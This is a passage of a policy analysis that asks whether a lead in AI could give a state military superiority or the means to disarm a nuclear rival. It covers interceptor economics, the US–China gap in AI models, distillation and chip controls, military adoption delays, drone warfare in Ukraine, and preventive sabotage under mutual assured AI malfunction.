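The example also matches one interceptor to one missile. If each extra missile in a salvo requires 1,600 more interceptors in orbit, countering a $1 million missile costs $160 million even at $100,000 per interceptor. The break-even price would be $625 per interceptor. Real intercontinental missiles cost far more than $1 million, but even at $50 million each, the break-even price would be only about $31,000. Pimpale's argument works better for satellites and drones that search for targets, because the attacker does not have to buy another set for every missile its rival adds.

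#### Whether costs could fall tenfold

Pimpale supports his forecast with the financial accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. They spend 28 to 48 per cent of their budgets on research and development, 21 to 22 per cent on administration and sales, and the remaining 31 to 51 per cent on making and launching their products. This last share covers materials, physical work and some engineering.

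If AI made all the research and administration free, total costs would fall by a factor of only two to three. For a tenfold fall, the cost of making and launching the products would also have to drop by about 70 to 80 per cent. Pimpale argues that the price of bought-in parts includes a lot of office work. A star tracker, which measures which way a satellite is pointing, can cost over $100,000, although its physical components may cost only a few thousand. Large savings are therefore possible, but AI would have to cut office costs at every supplier.

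His evidence is less relevant to mass-produced interceptors. A company that builds a few rockets has few units to spread its design costs over, while a government buying 100,000 interceptors would already pay little per unit for design. So AI would save a smaller share of the price, and most of the rest would go to materials, factory work and launches. Prices could still fall tenfold from today's level, but much of that fall would come from producing in volume, which a rival can also do.

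#### Whether the mid-2030s is realistic

In setting his date, Pimpale may have underestimated both how fast AI would improve and how long the hardware would take. He estimated that AI in early 2026 could complete software tasks of about an hour with 80 per cent reliability, and expected it to handle tasks of several days in the early 2030s. By December 2026, the best models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

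Hardware still takes time to build and test. Suppose a ten-year weapons programme consists of six years of design and paperwork and four years of construction and flight tests. If AI makes the design and paperwork ten times as fast, the programme takes 4.6 years. Even if they took no time, the programme would take four years.

Current programmes show both kinds of delay. America's new Sentinel missile is at least four years late and about 81 per cent over its original cost. Kristensen and Korda blame poor work by contractors and unrealistic planning, which AI might improve. Russia's Sarmat missile is more than eight years late and has failed most of its flight tests, including one in 2025 that badly damaged the launch site. Pimpale estimates that a state with a large enough lead in AI would need two to five years to build a disarming capability, which is possible but fast compared with these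 programmes.

#### Whether the defender's costs stay fixed

The assumption that only the leader's costs fall is the weakest part of the case. A rival with its own AI industry would get the same savings later. In the table below, the leader starts by spending $10 to cancel each dollar of its rival's missiles. Both sides' costs fall steadily to a tenth of their original level, but the rival's start falling later. Each figure is the leader's lowest cost to cancel one dollar of missiles.

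| Time for costs to fall tenfold | 7-month lead | 2-year lead | 5-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | $7.60 | $4.00 | $1.00 |
| 2 years | $5.10 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| 1 year | $2.60 | $1.00 | $1.00 |

Pimpale puts the present American lead over China at about seven months. That lead would never eliminate the leader's ten-to-one cost disadvantage, even if costs fell tenfold in a year. A longer lead could eliminate it for a while, but the disadvantage would return once the rival had made the same savings. The rival also starts with hundreds of missiles already paid for and can add decoys more cheaply than missiles.

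Some of the defender's responses, such as building more warheads, take longer. Kristensen and colleagues think China has enough plutonium and enriched uranium for about 1,000 warheads by around 2030, but would have to produce more of these materials to build many more. AI cannot quickly remove this limit. China could still build empty silos and dummy launchers, which would use up an attacker's warheads without requiring any plutonium.

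### China, Russia and smaller nuclear powers

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that the United States probably could not disarm China, because China could use its own AI to protect its forces. The essay gives too little weight to the short term. Most of China's warheads are in storage, it has few submarines, and its early-warning system is unfinished. China's AI industry would help correct these weaknesses only if China noticed the danger in time.

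Russia has no significant AI industry, but it has seven times as many warheads as China, and many more of them are ready to use. Pimpale expects Russia to rely on models that anyone can download, which he thinks would be several years behind the best. Those could be good enough for designing decoys, and China might supply better models. According to *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, Russia is more likely to decline as its economy falls behind than to lose its weapons in a strike. If so, an AI lead could reduce Russia's influence without defeating its deterrent.

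North Korea is much more exposed, with perhaps 60 warheads and little ability to develop AI. If a strike destroyed 80 per cent of them, 12 would remain, about as many as the present American interceptors could engage if four were fired at each warhead. A modest improvement in finding launchers could therefore change an American president's estimate of the damage from retaliation, although even a single surviving warhead might reach Seoul or Tokyo, which are much closer.

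Some small arsenals are harder to destroy than others. Britain has only 225 warheads, but it keeps one submarine at sea with about 40 of them, and an attacker would have to find that submarine to disarm Britain. Before attacking the United States, China would have to consider the submarines of Britain and France, which are both American allies. An American attack on China would leave Russia's forces intact and probably on alert.

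### How large and how sudden a lead would have to be

Pimpale thinks a surprise attack in peacetime is the most feasible kind, because most launchers are in their garrisons, most submarines are in port and leaders are not expecting war. But the attacker would need years to build tens of thousands of interceptors and an ocean-wide network of sensors. A rival that noticed could send its launchers and submarines out within days, and the attacker would lose the advantage of surprise. Pimpale suggests disguising weapons in orbit as something else, such as space data centres, but the disguise would have to last for years.

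A state that suddenly gained a lead would therefore have to rely mainly on existing sensors and weapons. For example, it might find that new software could locate all of a rival's submarines using data it was already collecting. It could then attack within weeks, before the rival adapted, but it would have no large missile defence to stop the weapons it missed. Such an attack seems more conceivable against China in its present peacetime posture than against Russia. In either case, the attacker would have almost no way to test the software beforehand.

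A slower route would require a lead that lasted throughout construction. Against China, that means at least the two to five years in Pimpale's estimate, and probably longer, because China can add silos and decoys while the attacker builds. A seven-month lead is well short of that. The attacker's costs would also have to fall far more than tenfold relative to China's. Against Russia, the lead in AI may already be long enough, but the attacker would still need years of visible construction and would face a much larger force.

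No source gives a reliable estimate of how capable AI would have to be for either route to work. On present evidence, a lead of months would not be enough to disarm Russia or China safely, and a lead of several years would be enough only if the rival failed to respond. A discovery in physics that exposed submarines could shorten the lead needed, while cheap decoys could make even a ten-year lead insufficient.

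## How long an AI lead lasts and how much of it becomes military power

In 2026, the best American AI models were roughly four to eight months ahead of the best Chinese ones. Building the capability to disarm a rival would take years, much longer than that lead. Armed forces also have to turn better models into better weapons and decisions, which may take longer than building the models.

### The gap between American and Chinese models

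Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On that index, every frontier model since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this newer Chinese model, released on 16 June, was similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the previous December, and similar in cyber tasks to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February. That makes the lag about six months overall and four in cyber tasks. Epoch AI's figures are close to CAISI's, and Epoch AI is independent, whereas CAISI belongs to a government that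 would like to be ahead. Both CAISI tests predate GPT-6 Astra, so the gap at the end of 2026 is less certain.

CAISI's scores show that the gap depends heavily on the test. The last column gives the highest score among three American models: Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Best American model tested |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | 98.6 | 100.0 |
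| Graduate science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 95.5 |
| Repairing faults in public code (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3 | 89.6 |
| Rewriting software in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 80.1 |
| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive) | 39.3 | 70.5 |
| Exploiting flaws in Chrome's code engine (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 57.2 |

The models score nearly the same on mathematics tests because both are close to full marks. The gap is much wider on the harder software and hacking tests, which are closer to military uses. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford University's AI Index put the gap between the two countries' top models at 2.7 per cent. A mix of tests with many easy questions could produce such a small gap even if the leader was far ahead on difficult work.

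Public tests may also overstate a model's ability, because the questions can end up in its training data. Z.ai rated GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. But GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a test that CAISI wrote and has kept private.

Converting scores into months also requires choosing a point on the American frontier to measure from, as scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Suppose a Chinese model scores 150 in July, and the American frontier stood at 148 in January and 153 in April. The Chinese model is six months behind the American model that scored just below it and three months behind the one that scored just above it. Drawing a straight line between the two gives a lag of 4.8 months. Choices like this could account for much of the difference between published estimates.

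The gap between the United States and China is wider in compute. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing performance in their data set in March 2025 and China about 15 per cent. The data covered only a minority of the world's AI computers, and showed where the machines were but not who was renting them.

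If the leader's computing doubled every year, a fivefold advantage would put it about 2.3 years ahead, but American and Chinese models are only about half a year apart. This may be partly because American computing is split among several companies and used for many things besides training. Chinese developers probably also get much of their progress from sources other than their own chips.

### How followers catch up

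Researchers publish many of their methods, and even when a method stays secret, a model built with it shows rivals what is possible. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. It did not explain in detail how it had trained them. DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later and published its method.

Some developers also publish their finished models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone with enough chips can run or modify the models. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026. This matters most for states with little AI industry. Pimpale expected Russia to depend on downloadable models several years behind the best, a much longer delay than Epoch AI found.

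A follower can also distil a stronger model by training its own on the stronger model's answers, which lets it copy skills that would have been expensive to discover. It cannot copy anything that users never see, or distil a model that the leader has not released. A company that sells access to its best model therefore helps followers catch up, but if it withholds the model, it loses income that could have paid for the next one.

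On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). Distillation is common and is not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique in talks that July (Reuters, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026). An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

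The public evidence does not settle this. GLM-5.2 could have done badly on a private test because it had copied answers to familiar kinds of question, or because its developers had prepared it for public tests. If the American official is right, blocking distillation should lengthen the Chinese lag within a few model generations. If the lag does not grow, published methods and Chinese research probably matter more than distillation.

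Theft can close the gap completely, at least temporarily. A rival that steals the weights of the leader's best unreleased model can run it without the developer's restrictions. But the theft does not provide the chips or research staff needed to build a successor, so the rival falls behind again when the leader trains a better model, unless it steals that one too.

Export controls also slow the follower by limiting its computing power. Washington had restricted the sale of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could still use them in data centres in other countries. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes an American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 and requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide Chinese companies with significant computing power. Unnamed sources told The Business Times (2026)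 that if Moonshot lost all access to advanced chips abroad, it would expect to wait a year or more between major releases, twice as long as now.

### AI that speeds up AI research

A lead could also grow because the leader's models help it build better ones. METR's assessment of Anthropic, which Anthropic redacted heavily, is the most detailed outside evidence on this. METR spent 11 weeks on it with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. It compared the growth in Anthropic's test scores since October 2025 with that between March 2024 and October 2025.

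The newer rate was 1.9 times the older one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the present acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

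METR's estimate of the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when it included models from all developers, and this lower figure may be its most interesting one for rivalry between states. To explain the difference, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later growth look steeper, or that Anthropic tunes its models to the tests less than others do. The figures do not show one country accelerating while the other stands still. METR examined a single American company, and there is no comparable public assessment of a Chinese one.

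Epoch AI's data are weak evidence of the same acceleration. It calculates that the frontier has advanced by 14 index points a year since September 2024. In 2026, the best open-weight models were eight points and four months behind the frontier, which implies that the frontier was advancing at 24 points a year, 1.7 times the longer-run rate. Averages over a few months are not very reliable, though, because new models raise the frontier in jumps.

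OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026) measures how much research the company's AI agents can do. It covers tasks that researchers handed to these agents, which are programs that carry out a job in many steps. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the main results.

| Time the task would take a person | Completed without help, March | Completed without help, October |
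|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, so some of the improvement may come from better choices. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded in 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but failed in 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for running finished models. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at list prices, up from a little over $600 in mid-August, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026).

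Research does not necessarily speed up in proportion to how much researchers use AI. OpenAI expects that as other work gets faster, the main constraints will become the supply of computing and the tasks that are hardest to automate. Thomas Kwa of METR similarly notes that if coding takes half of a researcher's time and the other half cannot be shortened, even instant coding would only double the researcher's output.

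Suppose one country starts six months ahead of its rival. If one unit of progress is a month of research at the old pace, the leader begins at 6 and the follower at 0. The table shows where they stand a year later under four assumptions.

| Over the year | Leader | Follower | Gap in progress | Lead in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep the old pace | 18 | 12 | 6 | 6 months |
| Leader moves twice as fast | 30 | 12 | 18 | 9 months |
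| Leader twice as fast, follower also from month 6 | 30 | 18 | 12 | 6 months |
| Leader keeps the old pace, follower at half pace | 18 | 6 | 12 | 12 months |

If a leader six months ahead doubles its research speed for a year while the follower's speed stays the same, the gap in progress triples. The follower would then need 18 months at its current pace to reach the leader's present level. In calendar time, the lead grows only from six months to nine, because the leader passed the follower's present level nine months ago. If the follower's models also begin to speed up its research when they reach the level at which the leader's models did, the lead in calendar time stays at six months.

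Halving the follower's pace adds more time to the lead than doubling the leader's pace does. This is the best argument for chip controls, if they do slow research that much. Moonshot's estimate is of the time between releases, and a company that releases half as often may advance further with each one. None of the four cases produces a lead of several years within one year, although the second would eventually produce one if the leader kept up its double speed for several years and the follower never accelerated.

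### From better models to armed forces

Armed forces take time to acquire a capability after a company trains a model that has it. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, in *Engines of power*, argue that strategists have relied too much on examples of narrow inventions, such as the nuclear weapon and the aircraft carrier. They compare AI with general-purpose technologies such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer. These changed armed forces broadly, but only after a delay, and much of the benefit came indirectly through a more productive economy.

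Ding and Dafoe's main example is electricity, which reached armies and navies over several decades, through communications, lighting and the machinery of the factories that supplied them. They expect a technology of this kind to favour armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry in it. That would help both the United States and China, and would leave Russia at a disadvantage even if it could download good models.

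A country's lead in fielded AI equals its lead in models plus its rival's adoption time, minus its own. Suppose country A is six months ahead in models but takes five years to put a new capability into service, while country B takes four. B's forces will have the capability six months before A's. When the lead in models is months and adoption takes years, a modest difference in adoption time outweighs the entire lead in models.

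Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, stresses assimilation, an organisation's ability to absorb a technology and adapt its working habits to it. In *Artificial Intelligence, Cybersecurity, and National Security* (2025), written for the research organisation RAND, he urges American security agencies to prepare to absorb AI much faster than they are used to. He is particularly concerned with cyber operations, where even a short lead might matter.

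AI may spread faster than electricity did, because a data centre can serve a new model to millions of users at once. Military work that resembles office work, such as translating intercepted messages or planning supplies, could benefit almost as quickly. But a new missile guidance system still has to go through flight tests, production and training. The delay that Ding and Dafoe describe is therefore likely to range from months to many years within the same armed force.

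### RAND's four competitions

*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., RAND, 2026) is a preliminary assessment of which ways of fighting AI would favour. It divides warfare into four contests and concludes that the United States should use AI to support "mass, deception, mission command, and cyber resilience".

#### Quantity and quality

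Software can replace pilots and drivers, so a state can operate more vehicles than it has trained operators. ScienceBlog describes a case from the RAND report in which 950 cheap, simple drones defeat a more sophisticated force. The calculation uses a model from the First World War, in which a force's strength is the effectiveness of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units.

Under that rule, 475 better drones would each have to be four times as effective as the cheap ones to match 950 of them. If better AI doubles each drone's effectiveness, it makes up for a numerical disadvantage of only 1.4 to one. The rule assumes that every drone can attack any enemy drone. Where only a few can fight at once, numbers matter less, and doubling effectiveness makes up for a disadvantage of two to one.

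#### Hiding and finding

AI can help the side that is searching, but it may instead help the side that is hiding, and RAND's advice to invest in deception reflects that possibility. Suppose a defender has 20 real missile launchers and 180 decoys, and the attacker's software recognises 90 per cent of the launchers but mistakes 10 per cent of the decoys for launchers. It will pick out 18 launchers and 18 decoys, so if the attacker fires the same number of missiles at each, half of them will be wasted.

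Software that recognises 99 per cent of launchers and mistakes only 1 per cent of decoys for launchers would nearly eliminate the waste of missiles on decoys. But the defender can respond with better decoys. If the decoys give the sensor exactly the same signal as launchers, no software can tell them apart, and a missile fired at any of the 200 objects has a 10 per cent chance of hitting a launcher.

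#### Centralised and decentralised command

AI could let a headquarters track thousands of units at once and direct each one. That is only useful while the units can communicate with headquarters, and an enemy will try to jam or cut the links. Under mission command, which RAND favours, senior officers set the aim and their subordinates decide how to achieve it. AI can support this too, by giving a small unit some of the analysis that only a headquarters used to have.

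Where a military runs its AI models affects how much a lead in frontier models is worth. The largest models run in data centres and suit a headquarters. A unit that has lost its connection depends on a small model in its own equipment, and a state that is months behind at the frontier may have small models that are just as good.

#### Cyber attack and defence

A lead in AI models should become military power soonest in cyber operations, which require little manufacturing. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, observes that most publicly known cyber operations have had smaller effects than strategists expected. He thinks the main limit has been a shortage of experts, which AI will ease.

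*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence of how quickly AI is making hacking more accessible. In an earlier RAND study, people who attempted hacking tasks with AI did not do significantly better than people without it, and almost nobody solved the harder tasks. By April 2026, AI agents had made hacking capabilities much more widely available, even to people with no special skill.

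This helps the leader, but it also helps anyone who can get a model that is a few months old. RAND's emphasis on resilience, the ability to keep operating after an attack gets through, makes sense in that situation. A state that can fight on with damaged networks loses less to an opponent's better model, whether the opponent is ahead by four months or a year.

### Drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine allows a rough estimate of what AI guidance has contributed to small attack drones. These drones usually need a radio link to a pilot, and jamming often breaks the link in the last part of the flight. Both sides have therefore fitted some drones with software that locks on to a target and steers the rest of the way without the pilot.

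In *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a CSIS study, Kateryna Bondar (2025) reports that autonomous guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. These figures don't come from a controlled trial, and results must have varied with the pilot, the target and the weather, but the effect is probably large. A unit needs nearly seven drones on average to hit one target at a 15 per cent success rate, compared with about 1.3 at 75 per cent.

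Raising the success rate further, from 75 to 90 per cent, would help much less, reducing the average number of drones needed per successful strike from 1.3 to 1.1. The software also depends little on frontier models. Bondar describes Ukrainian developers training small models on small datasets so that the models can run on the cheap chips a disposable drone can carry.

Drones can also avoid radio jamming without AI. Russia fielded drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which carries the pilot's commands and cannot be jammed by radio. The cable limits the drone's range and can snag.

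The effect of AI guidance on the war as a whole was harder to see. Ukraine made about two million drones in 2024 and bought only about 10,000 with AI guidance, so most drone attacks still relied on human pilots. Russia took roughly 4,000 square kilometres that year, less than 1 per cent of Ukraine's territory, according to the Institute for the Study of War. AI guidance made individual drones far more effective, but neither army had enough of an advantage in it to break through the other's lines.

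### Where better models stop helping

Kissinger and his co-authors asked when superiority stops being meaningful "in terms of performance". In a conventional war, the answer often depends on which resource is in shortest supply. Suppose an army has 50 missiles a day and fires one at each target. If better AI raises the number of targets it finds from 20 a day to 40, its attacks double. Going from 40 to 80 adds only ten attacks, and going from 80 to 160 adds none, although the army can then choose more valuable targets.

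A shortage of shells limited Ukraine's artillery. In January 2024, its defence minister, Rustem Umerov, told European governments that his forces could fire no more than 2,000 shells a day, less than a third of the Russian rate. Software that found more targets could not have made up for the shortage, though it could have helped gunners waste fewer shells.

Sensors set a similar limit. A better model can detect a faint pattern that an older one missed, but it cannot recover something the sensor never recorded, such as a vehicle in a tunnel. Once a model extracts nearly everything useful from the available images, the next improvement has to come from another satellite or a different kind of sensor, and a rival with worse models but more satellites may detect more.

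The people who use the system can also be the constraint. If three officers each take ten minutes to check a proposed target, they can approve at most 18 an hour, however many the software generates. A government could train more officers, or drop the check and accept more mistakes. A commander who has never practised with the software may ignore good advice in a crisis, or follow bad advice because it arrives quickly and looks precise.

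An armed force can waste an advantage entirely because of its doctrine, meaning its settled ideas about how to fight. In 1940, France had about as many tanks as Germany, and many French tanks had better armour and guns, but France spread a large share of its tanks among its infantry while Germany concentrated its own. An army could waste an advantage in AI in the same way, for example by using AI only to write its existing reports faster.

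These limits are weakest in cyber operations, which don't use shells and need few new sensors. Each improvement in a model can still let attackers into networks they couldn't breach before, so the measured American lead of about four months could have real military value while it lasts. But an intrusion only helps win a battle if it disables something the enemy depends on when other forces are ready to take advantage.

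## How a state that is behind behaves in a crisis

If a lead in AI takes years to become military power, the rival has years to react. It can try to catch up, protect its weapons better or bargain for a settlement. It can also launch a preventive attack, striking now because it expects the leader to be stronger later. This differs from a pre-emptive attack, which a state launches because it thinks it is about to be attacked.

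### The commitment problem

James Fearon traced some wars to private information about strength, but war can also start when neither side hides anything. Suppose one state is about to become much stronger. To avoid a war today, it promises not to exploit its strength later. Once it is strong, nobody can hold it to the promise, and its rival knows this in advance. Political scientists call this the commitment problem. Robert Powell showed in a 2006 article how a large shift in power can make bargaining collapse into conflict even when both states have complete information. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes the article as canonical.

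A simple model shows when the weaker state should attack its rival's AI programme. The weaker state holds a share w of whatever the two states dispute, and expects to hold a smaller share w′ once its rival is stronger. An attack succeeds with probability q, and the attacker bears a loss of c either way. The attacker keeps w if the attack succeeds and otherwise drops to w′, as it would have done by waiting. Attacking is therefore worth qw + (1 − q)w′ − c and waiting is worth w′, so the weaker state does better by attacking when q(w − w′) exceeds c.

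| Share now (w) | Share later (w′) | Chance of success (q) | Cost (c) | q(w − w′) | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.05 | Wait |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.20 | Either |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.25 | Attack |

A state that expects to lose a fifth of its share accepts the loss, but it attacks if it expects to lose everything. Even then, it would wait if it could count on keeping slightly more than a tenth. The stronger state would gladly offer that much to avoid an attack, but the weaker state cannot rely on this offer because the stronger one, once dominant, could take the last tenth as well.

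A state's decision to attack depends more on how much further it expects to fall behind than on how far behind it already is. A state that is far behind has no reason to attack if it expects the gap to stay the same, while a state that is level with its rival may have a strong reason if it expects the rival to jump ahead. A slow decline is less dangerous than a sudden one of the same size because it leaves time to adapt and to bargain at each stage.

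The cost of attacking matters just as much. In this example, no loss justifies an attack if that cost, c, is above 0.25, and for an attack on a nuclear-armed state it could easily be higher. The leading state's nuclear weapons therefore help to protect its AI programme. Israel's bombing of nuclear reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 fits this, since neither country had nuclear weapons. Patell and Guest point to a possible exception. A government might accept a risk of nuclear war to stop a rival that it expected to use AI to destroy its country's independence.

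### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) presents the best-known theory of how the weaker side would act, called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. In this form of deterrence, rivals respond to any state's "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance" by sabotaging the project.

Hendrycks and colleagues reason that a state's project to build very powerful AI threatens its rivals whether or not the state keeps control of the system. If it loses control, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, its rivals are at its mercy. They conclude that "superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities". On this view, a lead can become large enough to harm the leader, because a rival attacks before the leader can benefit from it.

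They describe a ladder of possible actions, from the mildest to the most severe:

- spying on a developer's staff, messages and buildings
- covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often
- open cyber attacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them
- physical attacks on the same targets
- wider hostilities, including threats against things that have nothing to do with AI.

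Hendrycks and colleagues think this kind of deterrence already exists by default, since large AI projects are easy to spy on and damage. They still want governments to maintain it, much as the superpowers limited missile defences in 1972 so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. States would explain to each other how they would escalate, agree not to fortify data centres, build them away from cities, and let inspectors distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services. The standoff is meant to give states time and a reason to agree on ways of checking each other's AI, and they do not expect it to last for decades.

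#### Knowing when to strike

A follower that attacks too early may provoke a war over a project that posed no danger, while one that attacks too late may find that the leader can already defend itself. The Modern War Institute's concern is that no state can observe the critical threshold, which would make the attack hard to time. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), also doubt that rivals could see a dangerous project clearly enough for the threat of attack to deter as reliably as the threat of nuclear retaliation does.

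Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state can use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, so it need not rely on spying alone. They suggest that AI systems could carry out the inspections and report only whether a site is building a destabilising model. One possible threshold is the point at which AI takes over AI research, which they call an intelligence recursion.

AI research is being automated gradually, so recursive self-improvement would have no clear start date. Even METR was unsure how to interpret Anthropic's internal evidence, and a foreign intelligence agency would probably know less. The government of a state that is behind would have to either attack without knowing whether the process had begun or accept the risk of waiting.

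#### Whether sabotage would work

Sabotage usually delays a project without ending it. Developers can keep copies of their models, and the United States has several leading companies with computing sites in many places. If a leader is seven months ahead and each successful attack delays it by three months, the follower needs three successes to catch up, and the leader will improve its security after each one it notices.

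Iran's nuclear programme is a discouraging precedent for a state considering sabotage. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iranian centrifuges, and Israel and the United States later attacked nuclear sites directly. But Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) reports that efforts to destroy Iran's facilities and make it negotiate away the programme have not yet succeeded. The United States and China would be much harder targets than Iran.

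In reply, Hendrycks and colleagues stress that a very large data centre is hard to protect. Burying one could take three to five times as long as building it above ground and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. The builder would still have to worry about hackers and disloyal staff. They add that training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so a developer may mistake sabotage for bad luck.

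Disguising sabotage as an accident has advantages, but it makes deterrence harder, because a government that blames bad luck for a failed training run has not learned to fear its rival. Hendrycks and colleagues partly address this by saying that each side's readiness to sabotage should be common knowledge, even if particular operations stay secret. Still, a state that wants to prove its readiness may have to carry out an attack that its rival recognizes as sabotage.

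#### Whether it would escalate

In the model of preventive attack, a state benefits from attacking when the loss of position it expects exceeds c/q, where c is the cost of the attack and q is its chance of success. With a cost of 0.2 and an even chance of success, the state must expect to lose more than 0.4. If covert sabotage cuts the cost to 0.02 and the chance of success stays the same, the threshold falls to 0.04. If sabotage is that easy, rivals might sabotage each other all the time, over ordinary commercial progress as well as bids for dominance.

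The sabotaged state can also hit back. In nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM it threatens to attack first, in response to research. The leader could promise to retaliate for any sabotage, which would raise c and might deter the follower. If the follower did not believe that promise, both states could move up the escalation ladder.

Hendrycks and colleagues think a clear escalation ladder, remote data centres and better cyber weapons would keep the conflict limited, and that physical attacks are probably unnecessary. They also argue that the alternatives are worse, because states could cheat on an unverifiable voluntary pause, and an openly announced race for dominance would provoke the same attacks with no agreed limits. This second argument is persuasive, but it makes MAIM more convincing as a warning to the leading state than as a stable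 system in which both sides feel safe.

### Automation by states that doubt their second strike

A weaker state can respond to the leader's AI programme by changing how it controls its own nuclear weapons, which is cheaper and harder to prevent than an attack on the programme. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) argues that this choice depends mainly on how far a state trusts its ability to retaliate. A state that fears losing its weapons or leaders in the first minutes of a war may hand nuclear tasks to less reliable software because it is faster, while a state with a secure second strike gains little from using software that might fail.

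Horowitz thinks this could explain why American officials sound unenthusiastic about AI in core nuclear roles, while Russia has shown interest in uncrewed nuclear-armed submarines and bombers. He suggests that North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, might also be tempted to automate. He presents this as a prediction because there is almost no evidence yet on how states will use modern AI in their nuclear forces.

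The danger also depends on how new the technology is. Horowitz expects people to trust a new military technology too much at first, then too little after some disappointments, and finally about as much as it deserves. The first period is the most dangerous because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's judgement without checking it. In 2003, American Patriot missile crews shot down friendly aircraft after trusting a system that had misidentified them. It would be especially hard to know how much to trust software that detects nuclear attacks, because there have been hardly any real attacks to learn from and developers would have to train it on simulations.

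A state under pressure is likely to adopt such software early, when users know least about its faults. But armed forces also want weapons that work and that they control, and Horowitz notes that faster detection could give leaders more time to think. China is a partial counterexample to his main argument, because for decades it had a small and vulnerable arsenal but kept most of its warheads in storage instead of automating their use. Political systems may matter too, since an autocrat who distrusts his officers might prefer to rely on a machine even if his missiles are safe.

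The leading state can also trust a machine too much. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) relays a CNN report that an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to produce an intelligence report in spring 2026. The intelligence report wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the US military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. A person supervised the model throughout, but the error still spread.

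### Launch on warning as the weaker side's option

Horowitz also warns that fear of fast, AI-driven warfare could push states towards launch on warning, or towards letting lower commanders fire without further orders. Both options help a state that is behind. In the earlier example, the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 200 nuclear sites. If the defender waits, about two weapons survive. If it fires before the attack lands, it can use all 200, so the attacker gains nothing from its better targeting.

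Kissinger and his co-authors asked what degree of inferiority would remain meaningful in a crisis. A state that is far behind in AI may still be able to do terrible damage if it has working sensors and missiles that are ready to fire. It keeps that ability by accepting a greater risk of firing by mistake, which its rival also has to live with.

The risk rises sharply in a crisis. Suppose a warning system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000. The more likely an attack seemed beforehand, the more an officer should believe an alarm.

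| Chance of an attack that day, before the alarm | Chance that the alarm is real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% |

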